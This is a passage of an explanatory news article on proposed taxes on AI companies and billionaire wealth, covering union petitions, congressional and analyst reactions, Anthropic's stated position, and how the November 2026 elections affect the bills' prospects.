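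Some labor unions want to tax personal fortunes instead. By late May, unions in California said they had collected more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth to fund health care, education and food assistance. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it but warned Democrats not to ignore the anger behind it. Unlike a higher capital gains tax, a wealth tax could apply to the founders of AI companies before they sold their shares. Anthropic says it will consult workers and unions directly as it develops its proposals.

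Republicans are divided. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI and send it elsewhere, and that he would rather have decisions about AI made in the US than in China. As with Michel's warning, the risk of AI moving elsewhere is greater with a tax on data centers than with one based on the customer's location. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of the AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad". He more firmly supported giving working people a say in how employers adopt AI and where data centers go.

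Tax analysts mostly urged patience. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center said the plans make sense if AI is the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web, but nobody knows yet whether it is. Muresianu of the Tax Foundation said the worst predictions "haven't really materialized". He would adopt only reforms that are sound in any case and especially useful in extreme scenarios.

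Anthropic's position is closer to Muresianu's than the headlines suggest, since neither would enact new AI taxes now. But Muresianu thinks ordinary tax reform could handle even extreme scenarios, while Anthropic expects the government to need new sources of revenue if unemployment passes its historical peak.

Some people who take the dangers of AI very seriously have also criticized Amodei's policy writing, because they think he asks for too little. In *AI #173*, an issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz called Amodei's June text "another soft-pedaling essay".

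### What the November elections changed

In June, Roll Call reported little momentum behind any of the dozens of AI bills in Congress. Democrats won both houses from the Republicans in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027, when the bills from Casar and Sanders lapse.

Democrats will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is in line to lead it, so his data center tax may have the best chance of a hearing. Democrats will also have a majority on the House Ways and Means Committee.

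Passing a tax will still be difficult. The Senate can pass one with a simple majority under a special budget procedure, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Until January 2029, a compulsory tax on AI companies would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Trump has so far talked about voluntary contributions, and one friendly remark from Hawley is little evidence that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

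If Democrats bring a tax to a vote in 2027, Anthropic may find it harder to stay neutral. The company would have to decide whether its "fair share" includes a tax imposed long before the third tier.
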